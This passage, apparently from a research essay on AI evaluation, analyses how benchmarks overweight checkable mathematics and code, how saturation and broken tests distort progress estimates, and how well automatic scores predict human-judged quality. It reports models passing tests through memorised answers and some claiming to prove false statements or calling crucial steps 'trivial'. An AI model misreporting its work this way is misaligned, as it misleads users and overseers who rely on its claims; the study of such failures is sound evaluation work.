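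Epoch's archive of benchmarks extends well beyond mathematics and code. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses 24 benchmarks from it, which span knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, agent tasks, safety and composite indices. This selection has no category for persuasion or physical skill, though it was made for a different purpose and is not the index's own list of components. An index made from the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 would be narrower, with nearly half its components in mathematics or code.

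### Benchmarks that go against the pattern

Some benchmarks cover much more of the economy. GDPval, OpenAI's set of 220 professional tasks graded by human experts, was the broadest in Wang and colleagues' study, covering 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. GAIA, a test of AI assistants, also covered 11 job families but only 11 skills. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks but covered only three job families, so breadth depends more on the choice of tasks than on their number.

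GDPval came out in September 2025, too late for that year's list of the most popular tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) write in *GDPx*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that by November 2026 GDPval had become the general-purpose benchmark that developers report most often in major releases. They consider it inadequate for current models because its makers designed the tasks before agents were common.

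Companies that sell evaluations have built more specialized tests. Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey offer a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks in 24 practice areas, about 30 times the number of legal examples that Wang and colleagues found. The tasks require finished documents such as memos, and the leading model scored 27.4%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law, consulting and accounting. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests tax work in 50 simulated settings with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one setting, an agent correctly compared two dates for selling a home but did not mention a later deadline that could cause the client to lose a tax break.

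These benchmarks reduce the lean toward code, but they still favor work that is easy to grade. Nearly all of their tasks end in a document or spreadsheet that a grader can inspect the same day. They do not measure whether an argument changed someone's mind or whether a plan succeeded two years later.

### Is employment the right yardstick?

A mismatch with the labor market matters only if the labor market is a sensible standard. One objection to that standard is that software serves every field. A program can price insurance or search contracts, so an agent that writes better code may also become more useful to insurers and lawyers. Wang and colleagues accept this point but reply that general programming tests miss much of what is distinctive about other work, such as the unclear objectives that managers face.

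Kan and colleagues call it a "mistake" to weight a benchmark by occupation or share of national income, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

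Kan and colleagues' argument depends on a revenue forecast, and they are promoting a product they built with 14 data suppliers. The argument also concerns tracking the most valuable uses of AI, which may not include the most dangerous ones. Even so, their standard supports part of the case against current benchmarks. Law is one of the 11 domains they chose but accounted for 0.3% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' study. The two standards conflict over fields such as insurance, which employ many people but which Kan and colleagues do not expect to be among the first to pay heavily for AI.

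GDPx also shows that including a field is not enough to monitor it. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Until some models pass, those tasks can't show which model is better or whether models are improving.

The occupational data also have gaps. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper that used workers' accounts of their daily duties to identify 79 tasks missing from the database in just six occupations. A map based on O\*NET can't show that benchmarks neglect a task the database doesn't list.

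The main weakness of employment as a standard for monitoring danger is that the number of people who do a job has little to do with the harm an AI could cause by doing it. Far more people prepare food than work in virology or computer security. A monitor concerned with catastrophic harm could reasonably ignore most of the empty squares on Mercor's map and still worry about persuasion, which has no square because it is not an occupation.

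## How does the imbalance distort estimates of AI progress?

An index weighted toward mathematics and code overstates AI progress when those fields improve faster than others and understates it when they improve more slowly. Current training methods make overstatement more likely. Understatement becomes likely once models get close to the maximum score on the tests.

### The size of the error

Suppose an index gives a domain a share w of its total weight, a monitor thinks the domain deserves a share v, and scores in that domain improve by g points. The index rises by the sum of w × g over all domains, but the monitor wanted the sum of v × g. The error in measured progress is the difference:

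error = Σ (w − v) × g.

Suppose an index puts 80% of its weight on mathematics and code and 20% on everything else, while a monitor would prefer 40% and 60%. If mathematics and code gain 30 points and the rest gains 10, the index rises by 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. The monitor's weights would give 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18. The second row of the table uses the same weights but assumes that models have nearly reached the top score in mathematics and code.

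| Gain in mathematics and code | Gain in everything else | Rise in the index | Rise with the monitor's weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 26 | 18 | +8 |
| 2 | 40 | 9.6 | 24.8 | −15.2 |

With only two groups, the error is the difference in weights (here 0.4) times the difference in gains, so a lopsided index is harmless if both groups improve equally. If the two rows were consecutive years, the index would indicate that progress had slowed by more than 60%, when the progress the monitor is meant to track had sped up by more than a third. The index would still correctly show that AI had improved, because both measures rise as long as no domain gets worse.

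An index of AI progress gives zero weight to any domain without a benchmark, so it misses all progress there. If persuasion deserves a tenth of the weight and improves by 40 points, the index misses 4 points. Monitors can't correct for this by reweighting existing scores, because nobody measured the gain.

Readers often treat one software test as an index of AI as a whole, which amounts to giving software a weight of 100%. Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly describes METR's time-horizon graph as a measure of software development, but then says that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the same habit on social media, where people post the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

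The worked example assumes that a point in mathematics is worth as much as a point elsewhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such fixed unit. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of extra heat, but an extra point on a benchmark may reflect a small advance or a large one. If Lewis is right, monitors can often say which of two models is better but not by how much, and the 8-point error above has no exact meaning. Even deciding which domain improved faster requires a common scale. Human working time is one candidate, which is much of the time horizon's appeal. But this scale is also uneven, since Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI.

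A weighted average may also be the wrong summary. If a job requires both coding and judgment, and skill at one can't make up for weakness in the other, the skill that improves more slowly determines when AI can do the job. In the first row of the table, that skill gained 10 points, so even the monitor's preferred figure of 18 would be too high. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* makes this point about the automation of AI research and of the wider economy, which probably depends on the last skills that AI acquires.

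### Training on what a program can check

The gains and weights in the formula are related, because developers train models with the same kind of automatic check that evaluators use to score them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program marks each one. The training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to *The State Of LLMs 2025*, developers typically use this method for mathematics and code, though they can extend it to other domains.

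Training and testing both need a supply of tasks and a program to score the answers. Once someone has built these for a field, AI performance in that field becomes easy to measure and improve. The domains with the largest weights in an index also tend to make the largest gains, which biases its estimate of overall progress upward.

Wei turned this connection into a prediction, the "verifier's law," which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Besides the four conditions for easy checking, Wei lists a fifth that helps with training. Solutions to the same problem should be easy to rank by quality, so that a model can learn from partial improvement. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but averaging over many questions gives a graded signal.

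Wei's reason is speed. When checking is quick and accurate, training can go through many small adjustments, each with plenty of information about what worked. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guessing and checking. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size, because a program can immediately check and compare proposed arrangements. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

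In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) reaches a similar view by comparing AI with ordinary software. In the 1980s, the best sign that computers would take over a task was that someone could write exact rules for it, as with bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy thinks the best sign is that a program can check the result, because a model can then practice. Practice requires a situation that resets after each attempt, allows many attempts and rewards them automatically. At other work, models have to improve through weaker methods, such as imitating examples, or through skills that happen to carry over from other training. Karpathy therefore expects creative work, strategy and tasks that depend on context and common sense to lag.

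Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that he lost trust in benchmarks that year because they are checkable almost by definition, so developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble the questions without copying them. Such training can distort estimates of progress in two ways. Models may really get better at mathematics and code than at other things, in which case each score is accurate but a broad conclusion from it is not. They may also get better at a benchmark's particular style of question, in which case the score overstates even their mathematical ability.

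### How strong is the verifier's law?

The evidence for the law comes largely from tasks that are easy to check. Wei notes that most benchmarks ever proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks without easy checks would struggle to become popular, so there are few records of how AI has done on such tasks. Success on checkable tasks can't show that AI improves more slowly on the others. Nobody has shown that the relationship is "proportional" either, since there is no scale for how verifiable a task is.

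Checkable and uncheckable work are also hard to separate. *rethinking verifiability* points out that a task with no check of its own may have parts that a program can check, or may resemble other tasks with known answers. An agent can also create checks while it works. For example, nobody can automatically score whether a business plan is wise, but an agent can check the plan's arithmetic and whether its deadlines conflict. Training could therefore improve some work that benchmarks can't score, and an index that omits this work would understate progress.

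Training with automatic rewards also had a smaller effect at first than some people expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there was a reasonable case that much more of this training would raise time horizons to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time for horizons was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so progress had become roughly 50% faster, but there was no sudden leap. Progress has since sped up again, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for November 2026.

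These figures fit the view that automatic rewards speed up software skills, but they can't show that software pulled ahead of other abilities, because they cover only software. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found that models kept improving on checkable tasks but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single result like this shows that models are behind on a task, but showing that they are improving at it more slowly would take repeated measurements in several domains on the same scale.

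### METR's comparison of time horizons across domains

METR attempted such a comparison in July 2025. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments. It then estimated time horizons from this much thinner data.

The model is close to the one METR uses for its own tasks, with an allowance for guessing. If a task takes a person time t, a model with horizon h succeeds with probability

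p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where c is the chance of guessing correctly. The slope β describes how much harder longer tasks are. Apart from guessing, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard ones, it found the values of h and β that best matched them. For many benchmarks it had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both numbers. For those benchmarks, it set β to 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. It drew the trend using only models that had set a new record.

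When scores are high, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope, β. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people an hour, guessing is impossible and a model passes 90% of the tasks. Its estimated horizon is 12.7 hours if β is 0.6, but 3.6 hours if β is 1.2. METR found that the slope it assumed for LiveCodeBench was too low, which made progress look faster than it did in the detailed scores. But on METR's own tasks, estimates that used an assumed slope were usually within 25% of the original ones.

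| Domain | Tests | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, MATH, mock AIME exams | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web page | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Data on Tesla's cars | Estimated by a different method | About 0.6 doublings a year |
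| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

A software index would misjudge computer use and self-driving in different ways. It would overstate what models could do on a screen but get their speed of improvement right. The computer-use horizon was 50 times shorter than the software horizon, a gap of between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use was therefore about two years behind software but keeping pace with it. For self-driving, the index would overstate the speed of improvement. At 0.6 doublings a year, the self-driving horizon grows by about half in a year, whereas one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

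Suppose the weights are those in the earlier example, and software and mathematics improve by three doublings a year. If all other domains keep pace, as computer use did, the index has no error. If they improve as slowly as self-driving, the index rises by about 2.5 doublings a year instead of the 1.6 that the monitor's weights would give. METR had too few domains with short horizons to determine whether such domains usually catch up or stay behind.

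Computer use is also a problem for a simple version of the verifier's law. A program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting or filled in the right form, yet time horizons for computer use were far shorter than in mathematics. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR mentions poor tools as a possible explanation for the gap, but doubts that they account for the results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

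The method has a different limitation with video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR therefore left video out of its main analysis, as it did any test whose difficulty hardly rises with length. Persuasion might be excluded for the same reason, since an argument that takes longer to write is not necessarily harder to make convincing.

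### Which domains enter the comparison?

METR warned alongside its results that people may build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress within months, which would make overall AI progress look faster than it is. People have little reason to publish a test on which every model will score zero for years. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slowing, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds if domains with slow progress seldom get a benchmark.

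The tests also omitted most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Some of the estimates of how long humans take were rough. For AIME, METR assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and for MATH, one of its researchers timed his own attempts.

METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in the speed of progress. A constant factor would make forecasts too early by a fixed amount, while a difference in speed would make their error grow every year.

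Later company data suggest that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the speed of progress. Naam found that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were dozens of times longer than those on research work inside OpenAI and Google, and reports that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the task length that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolation implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and part of the gap may come from how forecasters convert composite index scores into hours. The companies' figures also cover AI research, which is close to software, so they don't show how fast models improve at persuasion or physical work.

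METR's later work hasn't filled in the missing domains either. In 2026, its method page still cited the 2025 comparison to explain how horizons differ between fields. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The 2025 horizons are long out of date, but the comparison is still one of the few attempts to put such different abilities on one scale.

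### When the tests run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Saturation makes an index misleading because the index stops registering improvement in mathematics and code, even if models are still getting better at them. The index also gives little weight to domains that may still be improving quickly, as in the second row of the first table.

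METR's task suite reached this point in early 2026, when METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the newly expanded suite as nearly saturated. The effect is clear in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The model's 50% horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

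The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks long enough for the model to fail. The fitted curve depends on the task length at which the model starts to fail, and a handful of results now determine that point. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. METR later said the suite could reliably measure only up to 16 hours.

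Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a model can reach that limit. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Someone who tracked only the percentage of METR's tasks that models passed would have seen it level off during the same months.

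Adding longer tasks solved part of the problem. After METR extended its suite in November 2026, Faisal reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, more than twice the old limit of 16 hours. Progress in software had continued while the older tests became less able to detect it, so a flat score near the maximum is poor evidence of a slowdown.

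General reasoning tests had the same problem. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe they mostly followed. The tasks were text-only and easy to grade, took experts no more than several hours, and were ones where experts beat AI. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered this recipe obsolete in science, mathematics and coding. GPQA had lasted unusually long but was clearly saturated. On GraphWalks, which tests keeping track of large amounts of information, a single model, Claude Mythos, raised the best score from below 40% to 80%.

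Epoch AI proposes dropping at least one ingredient of the recipe. Three of its four options keep the easy grading:

- **Add images.** Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%.
- **Make tasks longer.** Models could play a long series of card games, to test whether they improve with experience as people do, or take on software projects that would occupy a person for weeks.
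- **Go beyond human experts.** FrontierMath: Open Problems uses mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can evaluate a proposed solution.

The remaining option is to accept answers that are hard to grade. Epoch AI acknowledges that all of these benchmarks take more time and money to build than the old kind.

In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, and automatic tests compare the two programs' outputs. Because the original program provides the correct outputs, the task can be very long without requiring a human judge. Epoch AI notes that such precisely specified projects also suit AI particularly well, because an agent can keep testing and improving its work until it passes. Most large software projects begin with much vaguer requirements, so success at rebuilding a program may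 overstate how well an agent would handle them.

Harder tests of this kind can still remove much of the error that saturation causes. Suppose mathematics and code had really improved by 30 points in the second case of the first table, but the old tests had a ceiling and showed a gain of only 2. The other domains improved by 40, so the true gain under the monitor's weights would be 36 points, while the old index rose by only 9.6. With harder tests that capture all 30 points, the index would rise by 32. The error would shrink from 26.4 points to 4. The remaining error comes from the index's weights, which longer coding tasks and harder mathematics problems do not change.

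## How well do automatic scores predict performance on work that no program can check?

The strongest argument against worrying about streetlight bias is that other abilities may improve along with mathematics and code. If models that get better at mathematics also get better at persuasion, research and management, a monitor can use mathematics scores as a proxy for those abilities.

A proxy can work for one purpose and fail for another. It may rank models correctly but overstate how good they all are, or measure their level accurately but not how fast they are improving. Monitors need the ranking to compare models, the rate of improvement to make forecasts, and the level to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

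Code and mathematics offer the easiest check on the argument, because people there have judged work that a program could also mark.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic and human marking on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without access to the developers' tests, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time.

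METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's attempts to judge whether the project could merge the code, meaning add it to the official version without substantial extra work. None was good enough. Four had passed all the tests, but METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task asked.

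Code that passed the tests had these faults, other than incorrect behavior, about as often as code that failed. In this tiny sample, passing the tests therefore revealed little about the qualities they did not cover. The result might also be less harsh for smaller or newer projects, because large, mature ones have unusually strict standards.

In a larger study from March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR did not tell them who had written what.

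The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes. Because reviewers' decisions vary, METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

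The test scores also hid differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 60 out of 95, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but often with poor code, so the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose.

The evidence that approval rates rise more slowly than test scores is weaker. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the benchmark at their release.

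The agents could not revise their code after the first attempt, whereas human developers usually improve theirs after review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. All five models are also more than a year old. The study is good evidence that a 60% test score did not mean an agent could resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

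### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

METR found that the benchmark's tests accept code that people would reject. OpenAI found that the tests also reject working code, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, from the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One test required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In almost a fifth of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

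About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this ceiling could explain much of the slowdown.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests required an option that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

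METR had also looked for wrongly rejected code and found it in only one of 27 tasks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have bad tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some broken tasks. Some tests are so loose that incomplete work passes.

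Strict tests lower a score, while loose tests and memorized answers raise it. These errors may not cancel out and may vary between models, so a coding score can be a poor measure even of coding ability.

### Answers, proofs and machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, evaluators can check a model's final answer and also ask experts to grade its written proof. The grading reveals right answers that the model reached by guessing or bad reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that models argued from examples or by trial and error more often on Olympiad problems that had a final answer than on those without one.

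*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between right answers and valid proofs. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection, graded 5,062 AI-written proofs. In one part of the study, they checked whether solutions with correct final answers also had valid reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers, but requiring a valid proof cut Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong in about 5% of cases, too few to explain the difference between the models.

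The gap could be much larger. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed a check of every step.

Human graders apply a demanding standard. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, *MathArena* (2025) told models that judges would deduct points for unexplained steps and give no credit for proofs that relied on obscure results. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human judges graded models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problems, and o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial" instead of proving them.

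A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform. The platform also uses questions drawn from the abstracts of new research papers. One test requires a final answer. In another, researchers alter a true statement to make it false and ask the model to prove it, and the model passes if it does not claim to have done so. A third requires a formal proof in Lean.

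| Model | Final answers in contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | Final answers in research | Not "proving" false statements | Formal proofs in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% | not tested |

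Models' scores on final answers in contests were a fair guide to how they ranked on Olympiad proofs and false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists results for seven models, and across them the rank correlation with final-answer scores is 0.86 for the proofs and 0.75 for the false statements. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

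Final answers were a bad guide to the level of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right answer to more than three-quarters of the contest problems but claimed to prove about 95% of the false statements, so someone who could not check its proofs could not have relied on them.

The history gives more support to the proxy argument. Models did well on final answers first, and their proofs caught up in about a year. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, although an earlier study had found that it grew with size. Scores on final answers may therefore be an early sign of broader mathematical ability. But developers may also have trained their models to write proofs, in which case the skill did not simply follow from getting answers right.

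AI models did worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate math contest. The best specialized model that Dekoninck and colleagues compared it with produced formal proofs for less than 19% of the full set of problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. The other 400 or so had no such code, so expert readers had to check them.

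### Do scores in different domains rise together?

Automatic scores in one domain mostly predict performance in other domains that people measure automatically. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures suggest that if a monitor had to choose one cheap test, its subject would matter less than one might expect.

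Researchers also use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

A score that combines many benchmarks can even predict results on a test that was not included in it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model one capability score based on 38 benchmarks. That score explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But time horizons mostly measure software work, so this did not test whether the score predicts performance in a very different domain.

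*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included tasks closer to ordinary work. The study covered 96 versions of leading models and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval's professional tasks and simulated customer service. Zhu withheld one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11 benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variance in the models' scores on the withheld benchmarks.

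This is some of the best evidence for the proxy argument, but the test was fairly easy. When Zhu withheld one work benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu did not check whether academic tests can predict practical work, which would have required withholding all four. Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variance, without any test of ability.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a validity study from September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues asked whether benchmarks agree because they measure the same ability. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and kept 48 for the main analysis. Model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests. One test can therefore substitute for another, but perhaps only because both measure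 the same thing. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that separate abilities rise together.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests with the same scoring format tended to agree more than two tests of the same concept. The clearest divide was between tests graded by a model and all the others. A trial with human participants differs from a multiple-choice test in both format and subject, so their results may well agree less than the published correlations suggest. The study can't confirm this because Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that needed human scoring.

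Safety benchmarks show that a general factor does not explain every result. Models often ranked differently on tests of refusal or bias than on other tests with the same label. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a question-by-question analysis of 100 models on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning. A factor analysis can only find abilities that the chosen tests require, so this one could not have revealed a separate dimension for, say, running a business.

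Predictions are also less reliable when they concern a specific skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 openly available models on well-known tests of common sense and on eight tasks that should require it. Once model size and scores on unrelated tests were accounted for, common-sense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks, mainly those about people's false beliefs and the physical effects of actions. They were poor predictors of performance on the emotion and sarcasm tasks, though part of this failure may be noise because the emotion task had only 31 items.

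Fewer studies compare automatic scores with human judgment. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher puzzle scores were not necessarily more popular. Popularity differs from ability, but many developers care about both.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

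Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations, "deep" and "contingent," that would produce the same correlations. If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability supports everything, so training on mathematics also improves unrelated work. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things.

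A monitor can rely on a proxy in the deep case, but in the contingent case the correlation lasts only while developers keep working on all the abilities at once. For example, a company could train a model specifically to persuade, making it far more persuasive without changing its mathematics score.

Epoch AI found hints of the contingent case in its own data. A single dimension of general capability accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The next dimension, which was only borderline significant, separated Claude models from others. Claude models did relatively well on agent tasks and relatively badly on images and advanced mathematics. A program can check both agent tasks and mathematics, so strength in one checkable field did not fully carry over even to another. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general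 score predicted, and lower on a test involving images.

Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training tasks, which would be less necessary if general training carried over well to those industries. Still, a company might pay for such tasks even if they also improved other skills.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that skills can partly carry over within a narrow field. They trained a small model by rewarding it whenever its verdict on a proof matched a human judge's. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 84% on new proofs of the same kind, and it kept part of the improvement on proofs unlike those in its training data. Negotiating and planning are much less similar to judging proofs, so this result does not show that the improvement would extend to them.

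In a direct test, researchers would give some copies of a model extra training on tasks that a program can check, and give other copies an equal amount of different training. People who did not know which copies were which would then judge all of them on work that no program can check. Comparing released models can't replace this experiment, because those models also differ in size, in data and in many other respects.

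Model graders may also extend training beyond tasks that a program can check. METR pointed out in 2025 that if these graders can reward good documentation or clear writing, developers can train for those qualities directly. Automatic test scores and human judgments might then converge, but only for the kinds of work the graders judge well.

### From measured to unmeasured abilities

Even a respectable correlation leaves a lot of room for error. The share of variance that one score explains in another is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25% and leaves 75% unexplained. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that the better of two models on the cheap test is also better at the other ability is

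1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. A coin toss would be right half the time.

| Correlation | Variance left unexplained | Chance that the cheap test picks the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.68 (Epoch AI's median between categories) | 54% | 74% |
| 0.79 (Epoch AI's median within a category) | 38% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 86% |

The rows for Epoch AI are approximate, since its figures are rank correlations.

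Two otherwise unrelated abilities can correlate across models because newer models are better at most things. If release date is their only link, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with release date. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variance in the main factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. Two otherwise unrelated abilities that each followed release date this closely would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

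The standard way to remove the effect of date is the partial correlation,

(r_AB − r_AD r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²)),

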